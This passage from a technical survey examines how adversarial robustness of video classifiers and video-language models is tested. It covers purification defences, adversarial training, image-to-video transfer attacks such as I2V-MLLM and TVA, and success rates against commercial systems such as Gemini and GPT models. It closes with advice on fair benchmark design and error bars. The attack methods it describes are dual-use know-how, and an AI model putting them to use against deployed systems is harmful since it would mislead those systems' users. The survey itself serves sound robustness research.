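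*FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts purification to video. During training, random noise replaces 40 to 80% of a clip's values to break up the perturbation, and a network learns to fill in the missing content. The paper reports accuracy above 87% under PGD, a version of the basic iterative attack, and above 89% under CW, which searches for very small perturbations. As the paper defines these attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier and ignores the purifier. Two of the three versions of FMVP also learn from examples of a known attack, so a high score against that attack resembles PubDef's score against surrogates used in its training.

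Tang and colleagues also tested FMVP with DiffHammer, an adaptive attack, and found it more robust than the rival defences. That comparison is more relevant to robustness than the 87% and 89% figures. Tang and colleagues criticise temporal shuffling and Defense Patterns for relying on gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the model's weakness.

Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, compress each video into a small set of discrete values and reconstruct it. They assume an attacker who knows the classifier's weights, but the attacks they focus on, including Geo-Trap, the geometric query attack described earlier, make little use of that knowledge. They report accuracy gains of 38.5% to 866.2% over existing defences, but these figures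 depend heavily on how badly the older defences did.

Song and colleagues also tried a patch attack aimed at the first step of their defence. A fuller adaptive test would attack the whole pipeline at the usual perturbation budget. This takes care because the defence rounds values to the nearest of a few cluster centres. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the true gradient through this step is almost always zero. The attacker can get around this by computing gradients as if the step left values unchanged.

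*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) tested its own defence against white-box attacks because they are more effective and harder to detect.

### White-box tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead of adding a separate step, so an ordinary white-box attack already accounts for the defence. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version for video called VFAT-WS. It computes each training perturbation in a single gradient step, mixes fine detail between frames, and trains the model to give the same prediction for mildly and strongly altered versions of a clip. Training took 40 minutes, compared with 229 for an older method, OUD.

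The table shows accuracy on UCF-101 for a 3D ResNet-18 at a budget of 16/255. AutoAttack counts a clip as robust only if it survives every attack in the set.

| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 42.5% | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| OUD | 42.4% | 36.7% | 26.2% |
| VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 41.0% | 31.3% |

For the three defended models, AutoAttack lowers the limit by about 10 to 14 points. It also increases VFAT-WS's lead over PGD adversarial training from 2.8 points to 6.8. A weak attack can thus understate the difference between two defences as well as overstate how robust both are.

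Some of the other PGD results can't be valid limits. On HMDB-51, the same network, after PGD adversarial training, scored 15.7% on clean clips and 24.4% under a PGD attack. The clean clip belongs to S(x), so a correct limit can't be higher than clean accuracy. Either the two tests differed in some other way, or the attack raised the model's accuracy. The AutoAttack score in this case was 10.6%, which is below clean accuracy.

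White-box attacks also need tuning. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) found that the step size is especially important, and that the best step size grows in proportion to the perturbation budget. A tester who raises the budget but keeps the old step size may therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

Image-to-video transfer can help catch such mistakes. If a white-box attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy and I2V leaves it with 45% on the same clips at the same perturbation budget, the white-box attack is too weak or the defence is masking the gradients. The tester should fix the white-box attack and, in the meantime, report a robust accuracy of at most 45%.

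## Does the test work on video-language models and commercial systems?

A video-language model takes a video and a question and generates a text answer. Usually, a vision encoder turns each sampled frame into features, and a projector converts those features into inputs for a language model, which writes the answer. Developers rarely train their own encoder. Many use a public image encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, and some leave its weights unchanged.

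An attacker can download the same encoder that the victim uses, so the surrogate and victim can be much more similar than they were with the older classifiers. The surrogate may even be part of the victim, with identical weights. In that case, if the attacker perturbs the frames that the victim processes, the encoder's output changes as the attacker computed, and this part of the attack is effectively white-box.

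The altered features must still change the model's answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate condition for transfer in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, and their measurements on images suggest that it is hard to meet. They compared the image patches that matter most to CLIP with those that matter most to LLaVA, an image-language model built on CLIP. The top fifth of patches for each model overlapped by 0.112 (shared patches divided by all patches in either group), close to the 0.111 or so expected from two random selections.

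The choice of encoder nevertheless has a large effect on robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several encoders in LLaVA. An attack at 4/255 reduced the score on OKVQA, a set of questions about images, from 56.3 to 11.7 with ordinary CLIP, but only from 52.0 to 39.9 with AdvXL-G, an encoder trained to resist attacks.

### I2V-MLLM

Linhao Huang and colleagues adapted I2V to video-language models in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (AAAI 2026). Their attack, I2V-MLLM, uses the image-language model BLIP-2 as its surrogate. The attacker selects 30% of the frames and perturbs them in 50 steps, with a budget of 16/255. As in I2V, each step moves the encoder's features away from their clean values. Each step also moves the output of BLIP-2's projector, the Q-Former, away from its clean values and from the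 features of a caption containing the correct answer. The attacker then copies each perturbation onto the frames that follow, up to the next selected frame.

This attacker knows the question and its correct answer, while I2V needs neither. The answer contributes little, though, since using the question alone instead of a caption lowered average success by one percentage point.

The four victims were Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. I2V-MLLM's average success rate on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, was 57.98%, compared with 35.80% for I2V computed on CLIP. An attack computed on Video-LLaMA, with perturbations copied between frames in the same way, fooled the other three victims only 22% of the time. On a second dataset, MSRVTT-QA, I2V-MLLM's average success rate is 58.26% in the abstract, but the four rates in the results average 60.76%. The survey *Adversarial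 Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists 55.48% and 58.26% for the two datasets, so the abstract's figure is probably left over from an earlier version.

Huang and colleagues don't list the victims' encoders. In their standard versions, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA use the same image encoder as BLIP-2, along with a Q-Former, while Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video use CLIP. LLaVA, which Huang and colleagues tried as an alternative surrogate, also uses CLIP. These are the success rates on MSVD-QA:

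| Attack and surrogate | Chat-UniVi (CLIP) | LLaVA-NeXT-Video (CLIP) | VideoChat (BLIP-2's encoder) | Video-LLaMA (BLIP-2's encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2V-MLLM, BLIP-2 | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| I2V-MLLM, LLaVA | 41.3% | 43.3% | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| I2V, CLIP | 32.2% | 33.4% | 41.1% | 36.5% |

Averaged over both surrogates, attacks succeed 55.7% of the time when the surrogate and victim are related and 50.2% when they are not, so being related adds about five points. The gap is larger for BLIP-2 alone, whose attacks fool its two related victims 69% of the time and the other two 47%. But those two related victims seem to be easier to fool in general, since LLaVA's attacks also succeed against them more often than against LLaVA's own related victims, by 11 points. Even the unrelated pairs have something in common, because both encoders learned from images paired with text.

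The LLaVA version of I2V-MLLM uses no text and has the same kind of encoder as I2V, but it beats I2V by 12 points on average. At least half of the 22-point lead over I2V therefore doesn't depend on captions or on BLIP-2.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

A success rate counts correct answers that became wrong and ignores wrong answers that became right. With older classifiers this seldom matters much. Here it changes the picture, as the averages over the four victims show:

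| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA, I2V | 35.8% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| MSVD-QA, I2V-MLLM | 58.0% | 56.0% | 26.8% |
| MSRVTT-QA, I2V | 30.2% | 34.8% | 32.6% |
| MSRVTT-QA, I2V-MLLM | 60.8% | 34.8% | 19.3% |

On MSRVTT-QA, I2V "succeeded" on 30% of the questions but lowered accuracy by only two points. If c is the clean accuracy, a the share of correct answers that become wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that become right, then

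accuracy after = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b

FMM, a white-box attack on video-language models, provides an extreme case. When the attacker computed it on Chat-UniVi and sent the result to Video-LLaMA, its success rate on MSRVTT-QA was 32.5%. Yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%, so about 16% of its wrong answers must have become right. Since the attack evidently did no net harm, a third of Video-LLaMA's correct answers on this dataset may be so unstable that almost any disturbance changes them.

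Random variation between runs can produce this pattern without any disturbance. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and each of the others correctly in half of its runs. Its accuracy is 75% every time. But one in six of the questions it gets right in one run will be wrong in the next, so a tester who compared two clean runs would report an attack success rate of 17%.

The tester needs two controls to measure this. Repeated runs on the clean video show how often answers change by themselves. Random noise as large as the attack shows how often they change under any disturbance of that size. The tester can make this noise by keeping the size of each pixel change in the attack and choosing its sign at random. If 10% of correct answers change in a clean rerun, 20% under noise and 48% under attack, the attacker's choice of direction accounts for 28 of the 48 percentage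 points.

The noise control matters even if the model is set to always pick its most likely next word. Clean reruns should then give the same answer, but a small disturbance can still change a borderline answer. The control matters most at small perturbation budgets. At 2/255, I2V-MLLM succeeded against Video-LLaMA 26% of the time on MSVD-QA, while FMM attacks computed on other models reached about 21% there without appreciably lowering accuracy.

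### Attacks from a public video encoder

*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has the public encoder a developer started from but knows nothing about the task the finished model performs. The attack, TVA, pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values. It adds a loss that compares clean and attacked frames in both directions, and a second loss meant to disturb the continuity between neighbouring frames.

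The first victims were four temporal action detection systems, which find when each action starts and ends in a long video. The surrogate was VideoMAE, a video encoder, so the test did not involve image-to-video transfer. Three victims used VideoMAE with its weights frozen, and the fourth, AdaTAD, used a fine-tuned copy. The table shows mean average precision, which measures how well a system identifies both the actions and their timing, on the THUMOS14 dataset at a budget of 8/255.

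| Attack | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40% | 49.85% | 49.85% | 53.17% |
| Basic iterative attack | 7.59% | 6.94% | 8.29% | 21.08% |
| FTM, best earlier attack | 3.55% | 3.40% | 4.60% | 14.17% |
| TVA with FTM | 0.79% | 0.40% | 0.45% | 3.05% |

Under the basic attack, the frozen systems kept about 15% of their original score and AdaTAD kept 40%. Fine-tuning gave some protection, but TVA removed most of it. In three runs on part of the dataset, AdaTAD's score under the strongest attack averaged 3.6%, with a standard deviation of half a point, so the result doesn't depend on the random seed. It is less clear how much the result depends on the shared weights, because Lu and colleagues didn't attack the detectors using an unrelated encoder.

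They also attacked three video-language models, using an encoder or projector associated with each model as the surrogate. In one test, of image-to-video transfer, the surrogate was SigLIP, an image encoder, and the target was LLaVA-NeXT. On the MVBench collection of video tasks, TVA succeeded 52.8% of the time and MI-FGSM, the basic attack with momentum, 51.5%, so TVA's additions made almost no difference with the image encoder. With LanguageBind, a video encoder, as the surrogate against VideoLLaVA, the additions raised success from 25.8% to 42.1%.

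### What the commercial results show

Using SigLIP and a budget of 16/255, TVA succeeded 48.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 mini. Both figures are for action recognition in SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark, so they don't measure how often the attack succeeds in open-ended conversation about a video.

Lu and colleagues drew 100 videos for each SEED-Bench task and counted attack successes only on questions the model first answered correctly. The standard error of each rate is therefore about five points at best, and about seven if a model answered only 50 questions correctly. The 15-point gap between the two systems suggests a real difference, but it could be partly due to chance.

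The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 mini would be hard to interpret even with more videos. Google researchers created SigLIP, so Gemini's encoder may resemble it more than GPT-5 mini's does, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published enough detail to check. Lu and colleagues also report no noise control or repeated clean runs for either system. GPT-5 mini's 33.3% is close to the rate at which Video-LLaMA's answers changed on MSRVTT-QA under an attack that did no net harm. Multiple-choice answers may well be more stable, but confirming that would require the missing controls.

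Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and five open models in *CAVALRY-V*. Their surrogate was InternVL-2.5-1B, a small vision-language model, and one of the victims was a larger InternVL-2.5. They trained a separate network to produce perturbations, mostly on captioned still images and then on videos, so attacking a new video needs no step-by-step optimisation. They measured the fall in the victim's benchmark score instead of counting changed answers, which avoids the one-sided counting described above. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is an average improvement over the best rival attack, not the share of answers that went wrong.

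### When is a written answer wrong?

Unlike a classifier's label, a written answer can be partly right, vague or correct in unexpected words, so researchers usually give the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to another language model, which judges whether the two answers match. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. In their example, the question is what a man is doing, the reference answer is "play", and the judge accepts "The man is playing the guitar." If an attack made the model answer "drums" instead of "guitar", the judge might still accept the wrong answer because the reference answer is only "play".

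A stricter test can give the same attack a much lower score. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, ran a targeted white-box attack on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. The attack tries to make the model describe a different video from the one it receives. It counted as a complete success only if the model named the target when asked for the main object or activity, confirmed that the target was present, and denied that the original subject was. With a budget of only 1/255, the attack met all three conditions on 35.9% of 128 video pairs. On 70.3%, the model at least confirmed that the target was present.

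The cases in between were often still misleading. In one, the attacker tried to make the model describe a film scene as a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described a woman peeling something with a knife in the film's outdoor setting, but called the main object a banana, which was in neither video. Asking about the original subject as well as the target also guards against a model that answers "yes" to everything.

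Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar relied on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and didn't check its decisions against human ones. A tester can check the judge by having people label a sample of answers to clean, noisy and attacked videos without knowing which is which. Judge errors that are equally common under noise and attack largely cancel in the comparison, but an attack may produce vague answers more often than noise does, and those are harder to judge. Refusals need a separate count, because a system that refuses to answer hasn't described the wrong action.

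### Hidden processing and changing models

A tester who attacks a closed system often doesn't know which frames it samples. Huang and colleagues perturbed 30% of a video's frames in a white-box test on Video-LLaMA. On average, 2.67 of the eight frames the model sampled were perturbed, and the attack succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 64% when all eight were perturbed. Copying perturbations onto neighbouring frames raised the average success rate of the I2V-MLLM attack from 33% to 58%. A closed system could therefore appear robust only because it sampled unperturbed frames.

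Some commercial interfaces accept only images, so the tester has to choose the frames. The tester then knows which frames the model sees, but an attacker wouldn't have that control over a service that accepts whole videos. The tester may be able to learn roughly how such a service samples frames by printing a different number on each one and asking which numbers appear.

The service may also resize or compress the video. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar fed perturbed frames directly to Qwen3-VL and didn't test re-encoding. Ordinary video compression could easily erase many changes as small as 1/255. Processing can weaken larger perturbations too. Lu and colleagues tested a defence that included dropping, smoothing and resampling frames, and it raised AdaTAD's score under TVA from about 4% to 24.7%.

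Before uploading, the tester should compress the clean, noisy and attacked videos with the same settings, decode them and measure how much of each perturbation remains. This detects losses on the tester's side, but the service may compress the videos again after upload.

A company can also update a model during the test. If accuracy on clean videos falls from 80% to 72% between the clean run and the attack, at least a tenth of the originally correct answers have become wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack. The tester can limit this problem by requesting a fixed model version, where the company offers one, and by sending clean, noisy and attacked videos in random order over the same period. Running the same small set of clean videos at the start and end would show whether the system had changed.

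### Tests on 2026 models

The recent transfer tests on commercial models used still images and were targeted, meaning that the attacker tried to make the model describe a second image, chosen as the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the usual scoring method. The victim model captions both the attacked image and the target image, and a judge rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

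*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on newer systems:

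| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |

The older attack alone would have made GPT-6 Luna look far more robust. Adding two surrogate models from outside the CLIP family also raised M-Attack-V2's success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. The scoring rule made an even larger difference. When the test counted matching keywords instead of using a judge, M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-6 Luna was 78%, 57% or 18%, depending on how strict the match had to be.

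These results make it plausible that image-based attacks would work on video in the same systems, especially if the systems encode each frame as they would a photograph. But the success rates on images don't show how often the attacks would succeed on video, where the perturbation also has to survive sampling and compression, and the model can use many frames. The commercial video results above are for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and the Gemini 2.0 generation, which are older than the models in these image tests.

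## What should a fair benchmark fix and report?

The closest thing to a standard robustness test for video classifiers is VCR-Bench, which Plinskiy and colleagues published in the ACM Multimedia proceedings in November 2026. They argue that earlier results are hard to compare because groups use different code, clip lengths, frame sampling and rules for combining clips. VCR-Bench fixes these choices. It decodes each video, samples clips by a fixed rule, applies the model's own resizing and cropping, and combines the clip predictions into one label per video. It covers 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and its code is open so that others can add more.

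VCR-Bench's 14 attacks include Square Attack, the geometric query attack, background mixup and several versions of the basic iterative attack, but not V-BAD or I2V. Background mixup uses a video model as its surrogate, so VCR-Bench doesn't yet test image-to-video transfer.

### What VCR-Bench measured

The main experiments used 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks had a budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations, and black-box attacks had 200 iterations. The paper gives averages over attacks for 19 models, including these five:

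| Model | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.09% | 60.66% | 27.96% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

TAdaFormer was the hardest of the 19 models to fool and R(2+1)D the easiest. Most of the others are close together, with 12 between 60% and 70%.

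It is hard to tell exactly what these averages cover. Clean accuracy on a fixed set of 100 videos would be a whole-number percentage, but none of the 19 models has one, so some runs must have used different videos or settings. The average number of iterations is 20 or less for every model, so black-box attacks that ran for close to 200 iterations can't have contributed much to the averages. The paper calls the attacks targeted, but for all 19 models, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, as it would if any wrong label counted as a success.

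### What an average over attacks hides

The defence experiments report seven attacks separately, and the attacks differ greatly in strength. Averaged over models, undefended accuracy was 5.2% under I-FGSM, the basic iterative attack, but 67.0% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The average over all seven attacks is 24%, but the strongest attack leaves only 3.8%, so reading the average as the models' robust accuracy overstates it by a factor of six.

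Averaging success rates across attacks can also rank models wrongly. Suppose a strong attack fools model X 90% of the time and model Y 70% of the time, while a weak attack fools X 10% of the time and Y 40%. X has the lower average, 50% against 55%, but Y is safer against an attacker who can use the strong attack, because that attacker has no reason to use the weak one.

The average also depends on which attacks are in the collection. Three of the seven (I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM) are closely related, so the average counts the same basic idea three times. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against applying many nearly identical attacks and recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Adding a weak attack doesn't change that score, but it makes every model look more robust if the attacks are averaged.

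The results include six defences, and the table gives average accuracy under three of the attacks. "Korhonen" is an attack adapted from research on image quality. The last column is an estimate of accuracy without an attack, calculated by dividing robust accuracy under StAdv by one minus the success rate.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | No attack (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 74% |
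| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 74% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 68% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 74% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 70% |

None of the six defences helps much against I-FGSM. Rotation helps most, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked videos by about five points. The temporal median, a filter that works across neighbouring frames, makes accuracy worse than having no defence under all seven attacks. Frame shuffling nearly triples accuracy under the Korhonen attack but does almost nothing against I-FGSM, so a tester who tried only one of these attacks could conclude that shuffling helps a lot or hardly at all, depending on which one they chose.

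Plinskiy and colleagues say they report adaptive attacks where the defence allows it, but they don't mark which results come from adaptive attacks. This matters for the Korhonen column, where rotation and cropping look very effective. If those attacks weren't adapted to the defence, the high accuracies may only show that a slight change of geometry breaks a perturbation that wasn't designed to withstand it.

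### Declaring the attacker

Adding I2V to VCR-Bench should take little code, since the framework already has a step for attacks that prepare their material offline. Deciding what the new scores would mean is harder, and starts with specifying what the attacker knows and can do. For I2V, the benchmark might specify an attacker who can download any public image model, has the whole video, may submit one altered version of it, and never sees the victim model's output. This attacker would know what defence the victim uses but not which frames it samples.

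A fair benchmark should fix and report how many submissions the attacker gets and whether he knows which frames the victim model reads, because both affect the score. An attacker with one submission can't try four surrogate models in turn and keep the one that works. If he doesn't know which frames the victim reads, he has to perturb every frame of the video, and the tester shouldn't give him the clip already prepared for the victim.

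Letting the attacker know how the defence works follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adopts. Under this principle, a system should stay secure when its design is public, and its secrets should be easy to replace. Random numbers drawn afresh for each video are easy to replace, but the choice of a temporal median filter isn't. I2V perturbs neighbouring frames separately, so such a filter might weaken the attack, but an attacker who knew about the filter could repeat one perturbation over several frames.

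A benchmark needs to state the attacker's access separately for V-BAD, because its attacker sees the top label and its score and can send thousands of queries. Both attacks can be tested on the same victim models and videos, but a single ranking would reflect differences in the attackers' access as much as differences between the methods.

### A frozen pool of surrogates

A victim's score under image-to-video transfer depends on the image models used to craft the attack, so replacing one of them can change the score even if the victim stays the same. The organisers should therefore publish the image models' exact weight files, give the set a version number, and rerun every victim whenever the set changes.

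Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, so an organisation should use at least three, and preferably five or more, including some very similar to the victim and some very different from it. They measure similarity with CKA and suggest cutoffs of about 0.55 for "similar" and 0.35 for "different", because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other. Attacks from similar surrogates should transfer best, but attacks from different ones may expose other weaknesses.

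Using varied surrogates is sensible, but CKA is a doubtful way to choose them. Cox and Bunzel don't test whether their rule finds more weaknesses than a random choice would, and Klause and Bunzel's comparison of 20 classifiers found no consistent link between CKA and attack transfer. The rule also gives each victim a different pool of surrogates, which suits a company assessing one of its own models, but a ranking needs the same surrogates for every victim.

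For a public benchmark, it would be simpler to choose surrogates by their architecture and training. The pool could include a convolutional network and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, a network trained on images without labels, CLIP, and an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network matters because PubDef was weakest against whichever group of surrogates its training had left out. For the same reason, the organisers might keep a few surrogates private and publish them after scoring a round of victim models. Developers couldn't train against those surrogates in advance, and others could still check the results.

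The benchmark should also record each victim model's weight file, the weights it started from, and the data used at every stage of its training. Readers can then distinguish attacks that succeed using surrogates related to the victim from those that succeed using unrelated ones.

### Separate victims for tuning

Wei and colleagues chose I2V's settings on models similar to those they later attacked. A benchmark should reserve some victim models and videos for tuning and exclude them from the ranking. It should reserve whole model families, since an attack tuned on SlowFast-50 may succeed against SlowFast-101 partly because the two models are similar.

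Every attack, including the older ones, should get the same amount of tuning. If the benchmark's claim is about attackers who have only image models, the tuning has to use only image models.

### Common budgets, files and running time

VCR-Bench allows white-box attacks a perturbation of up to 8/255, while I2V's published results use 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed just by spoiling the image, without exploiting a weakness the two models share. Its main test therefore uses 4/255, and it keeps 16/255 for targeted attacks, since damage alone seldom produces one particular wrong label.

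I2V has no target label, so the best remedy is to report its success at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The resulting curve also helps check the attack. Every clip allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so success shouldn't fall as the budget grows. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every frame plain grey, so if a model still beats guessing at that budget, the attack is broken.

A fair benchmark should save the attacked videos as ordinary files and apply each victim model's usual preprocessing to them. Li and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this preprocessing for images. Under a basic attack computed on ResNet-50, the victim models averaged 86.16% accuracy on perturbed images fed to them directly, and 87.79% when the images first went through the usual resizing and cropping. The difference is small, but it could be larger for videos, which also go through frame sampling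 and compression.

For V-BAD and other query attacks, the benchmark should plot success against the number of queries. For transfer attacks, it should plot success against running time on one type of hardware, because iterations take such different amounts of computation. Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off. In image-to-video transfer, the perturbation doesn't depend on the victim model, which limits the computation this requires. The tester can compute the perturbation once for each surrogate and video and send the same file to all 30 models.

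White-box attacks need this check as well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of iterations to see whether success rises, and estimates that white-box attacks on images at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. VCR-Bench allows 20. Attacks on TAdaFormer used 18.9 on average, compared with 11 to 16 for most of the other models, so some may have reached the limit before succeeding, and a higher limit might reduce TAdaFormer's lead.

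### Which surrogate's result should count?

Suppose a benchmark has two surrogates and a victim that labels 100 videos correctly. An attack fools the victim on 30 of these videos with one surrogate, on 40 with the other, and on 55 with at least one of the two.

| Score | Success rate | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over surrogates | 35% | picks a surrogate at random, submits once |
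| Best single surrogate | 40% | knows which surrogate usually works best, submits once |
| Any surrogate | 55% | tries every surrogate on every video |

The most useful score for judging a model is the share of videos on which an attack from at least one surrogate succeeds, because it gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. But this score overstates what an attacker can do with one submission, and it can only rise as surrogates are added, which is another reason to freeze the pool. TA-Bench reports the average over surrogates and the results for the best and worst single surrogate, so readers can see how much the choice of surrogate matters. A video benchmark could report these figures along with the per-video worst case.

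### Noise and white-box references

As with video-language models, the tester should also try random noise as large as the attack's changes. Without this control, a fragile model can seem to share weaknesses with the surrogate even though almost any disturbance of that size would have fooled it.

This control differs from the random search in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which tries at least 10,000 noise patterns on each input and counts a success if any of them works. That search checks whether gradient attacks are missing adversarial examples. It would be far too strong a baseline for an attacker with one submission, so the tester should draw one pattern per video or average the results of a few.

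A white-box attack on the same videos shows how much the transfer attack missed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* combines the two results in a normalised score:

normalised transfer success = transfer success rate ÷ white-box success rate on the same victim

If transfer attacks succeed 30% of the time on model E and 45% on model F, and white-box attacks succeed 60% and 90% of the time, dividing the transfer rate by the white-box rate gives both models a score of 0.5. This ratio helps show how well the attack transfers, but the models aren't equally safe, because the transfer attack fools F 1.5 times as often as E. The benchmark should report both rates alongside the ratio. For undefended video models, the division changes little because white-box attacks such as I-FGSM already succeed more than 90% of the time.

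### How many videos?

A benchmark uses a sample of videos to estimate a success rate over all the videos it might have drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If an attack fools the victim on a share p of n videos, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If an attack succeeds on 60% of videos, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points with 100 videos and ±5 with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many videos, so ±2 points would take about 2,300.

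Here n counts only the videos that the victim labels correctly before the attack, so for the same sample size and success rate, a less accurate victim has a wider interval. In a sample of 100 videos, n is about 87 for UniFormerV2 and 47 for R(2+1)D. At 60% success, their intervals would be ±10 and ±14 points.

The formula fails when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail. If an attack fools the victim on all 100 videos, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, wrongly implying that another 100 videos would certainly give the same result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals from this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 96.3% to 100% when all 100 attacks succeed. For 60 successes out of 100, it runs from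 50% to 69%, almost the same as the simple formula's interval.

Running more attacks on the same videos is no substitute for testing more videos. Using four surrogates on 100 videos gives 400 outcomes, but if an attack made with one surrogate succeeds on a video, attacks made with the others are likely to succeed too. At a 60% average success rate, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5 points if the outcomes are independent and about ±10 if all four surrogates always agree. Miller recommends treating outcomes that share a source as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. The same correction applies when a benchmark cuts several clips from one video.

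These intervals don't cover differences between training runs. VCR-Bench tests particular weight files, and a TAdaFormer trained with another random seed might score several points higher or lower.

### Comparing results on the same videos

Suppose attack P fools a victim on 60 of 100 videos and attack Q on 50. If the attacks had used different videos, the interval for the 10-point difference would be about ±14, so it could easily be chance. When both use the same videos, the tester can compare them video by video. Let b be the number of videos that only P fools and c the number that only Q fools. Then

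difference = (b − c)/n, with standard error √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The videos on which the attacks agree drop out of the difference. Two cases with the same totals show how much this matters:

| Only P succeeds | Only Q succeeds | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 10 points | ±8.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 points | ±13.7 |

In the first case, P is probably better. In the second, the attacks agree no more often than they would by chance, and pairing gains nothing. Both cases give the same published totals of 60 and 50, so a benchmark has to release the outcome for every video. VCR-Bench already writes these outcomes to a file. Others can use that file to recompute the any-surrogate score or to restrict a comparison to videos that two models both classify correctly.

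*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model isn't enough to compare models on a leaderboard, because the confidence interval for a difference depends on which two models are compared. A table of pairwise differences would be better. With 19 models there are 171 pairs, and if all the models were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce eight or nine false differences on average. A leaderboard should correct for this or group models that can't be reliably separated.

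When two models have different clean accuracies, their attack success rates are computed over different videos, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it counts every video for both models.

### Reading an invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 400 videos, and models C and D both label the same 320 correctly. C and D each started from a different public image model. The pool contains those two image models and four others unrelated to C or D. P and Q are image-to-video attacks that have the same running time and were tuned on victims other than C and D. The table gives success rates at 8/255, except in the last row.

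| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5% | 6% |
| Q, average over four unrelated surrogates | 18% | 24% |
| P, average over four unrelated surrogates | 20% | 30% |
| Q, victim's own image model | 45% | 30% |
| P, victim's own image model | 52% | 36% |
| Q, any of the six surrogates | 51% | 41% |
| P, any of the six surrogates | 58% | 47% |
| White-box | 99% | 98% |
| White-box at 2/255 | 74% | 61% |

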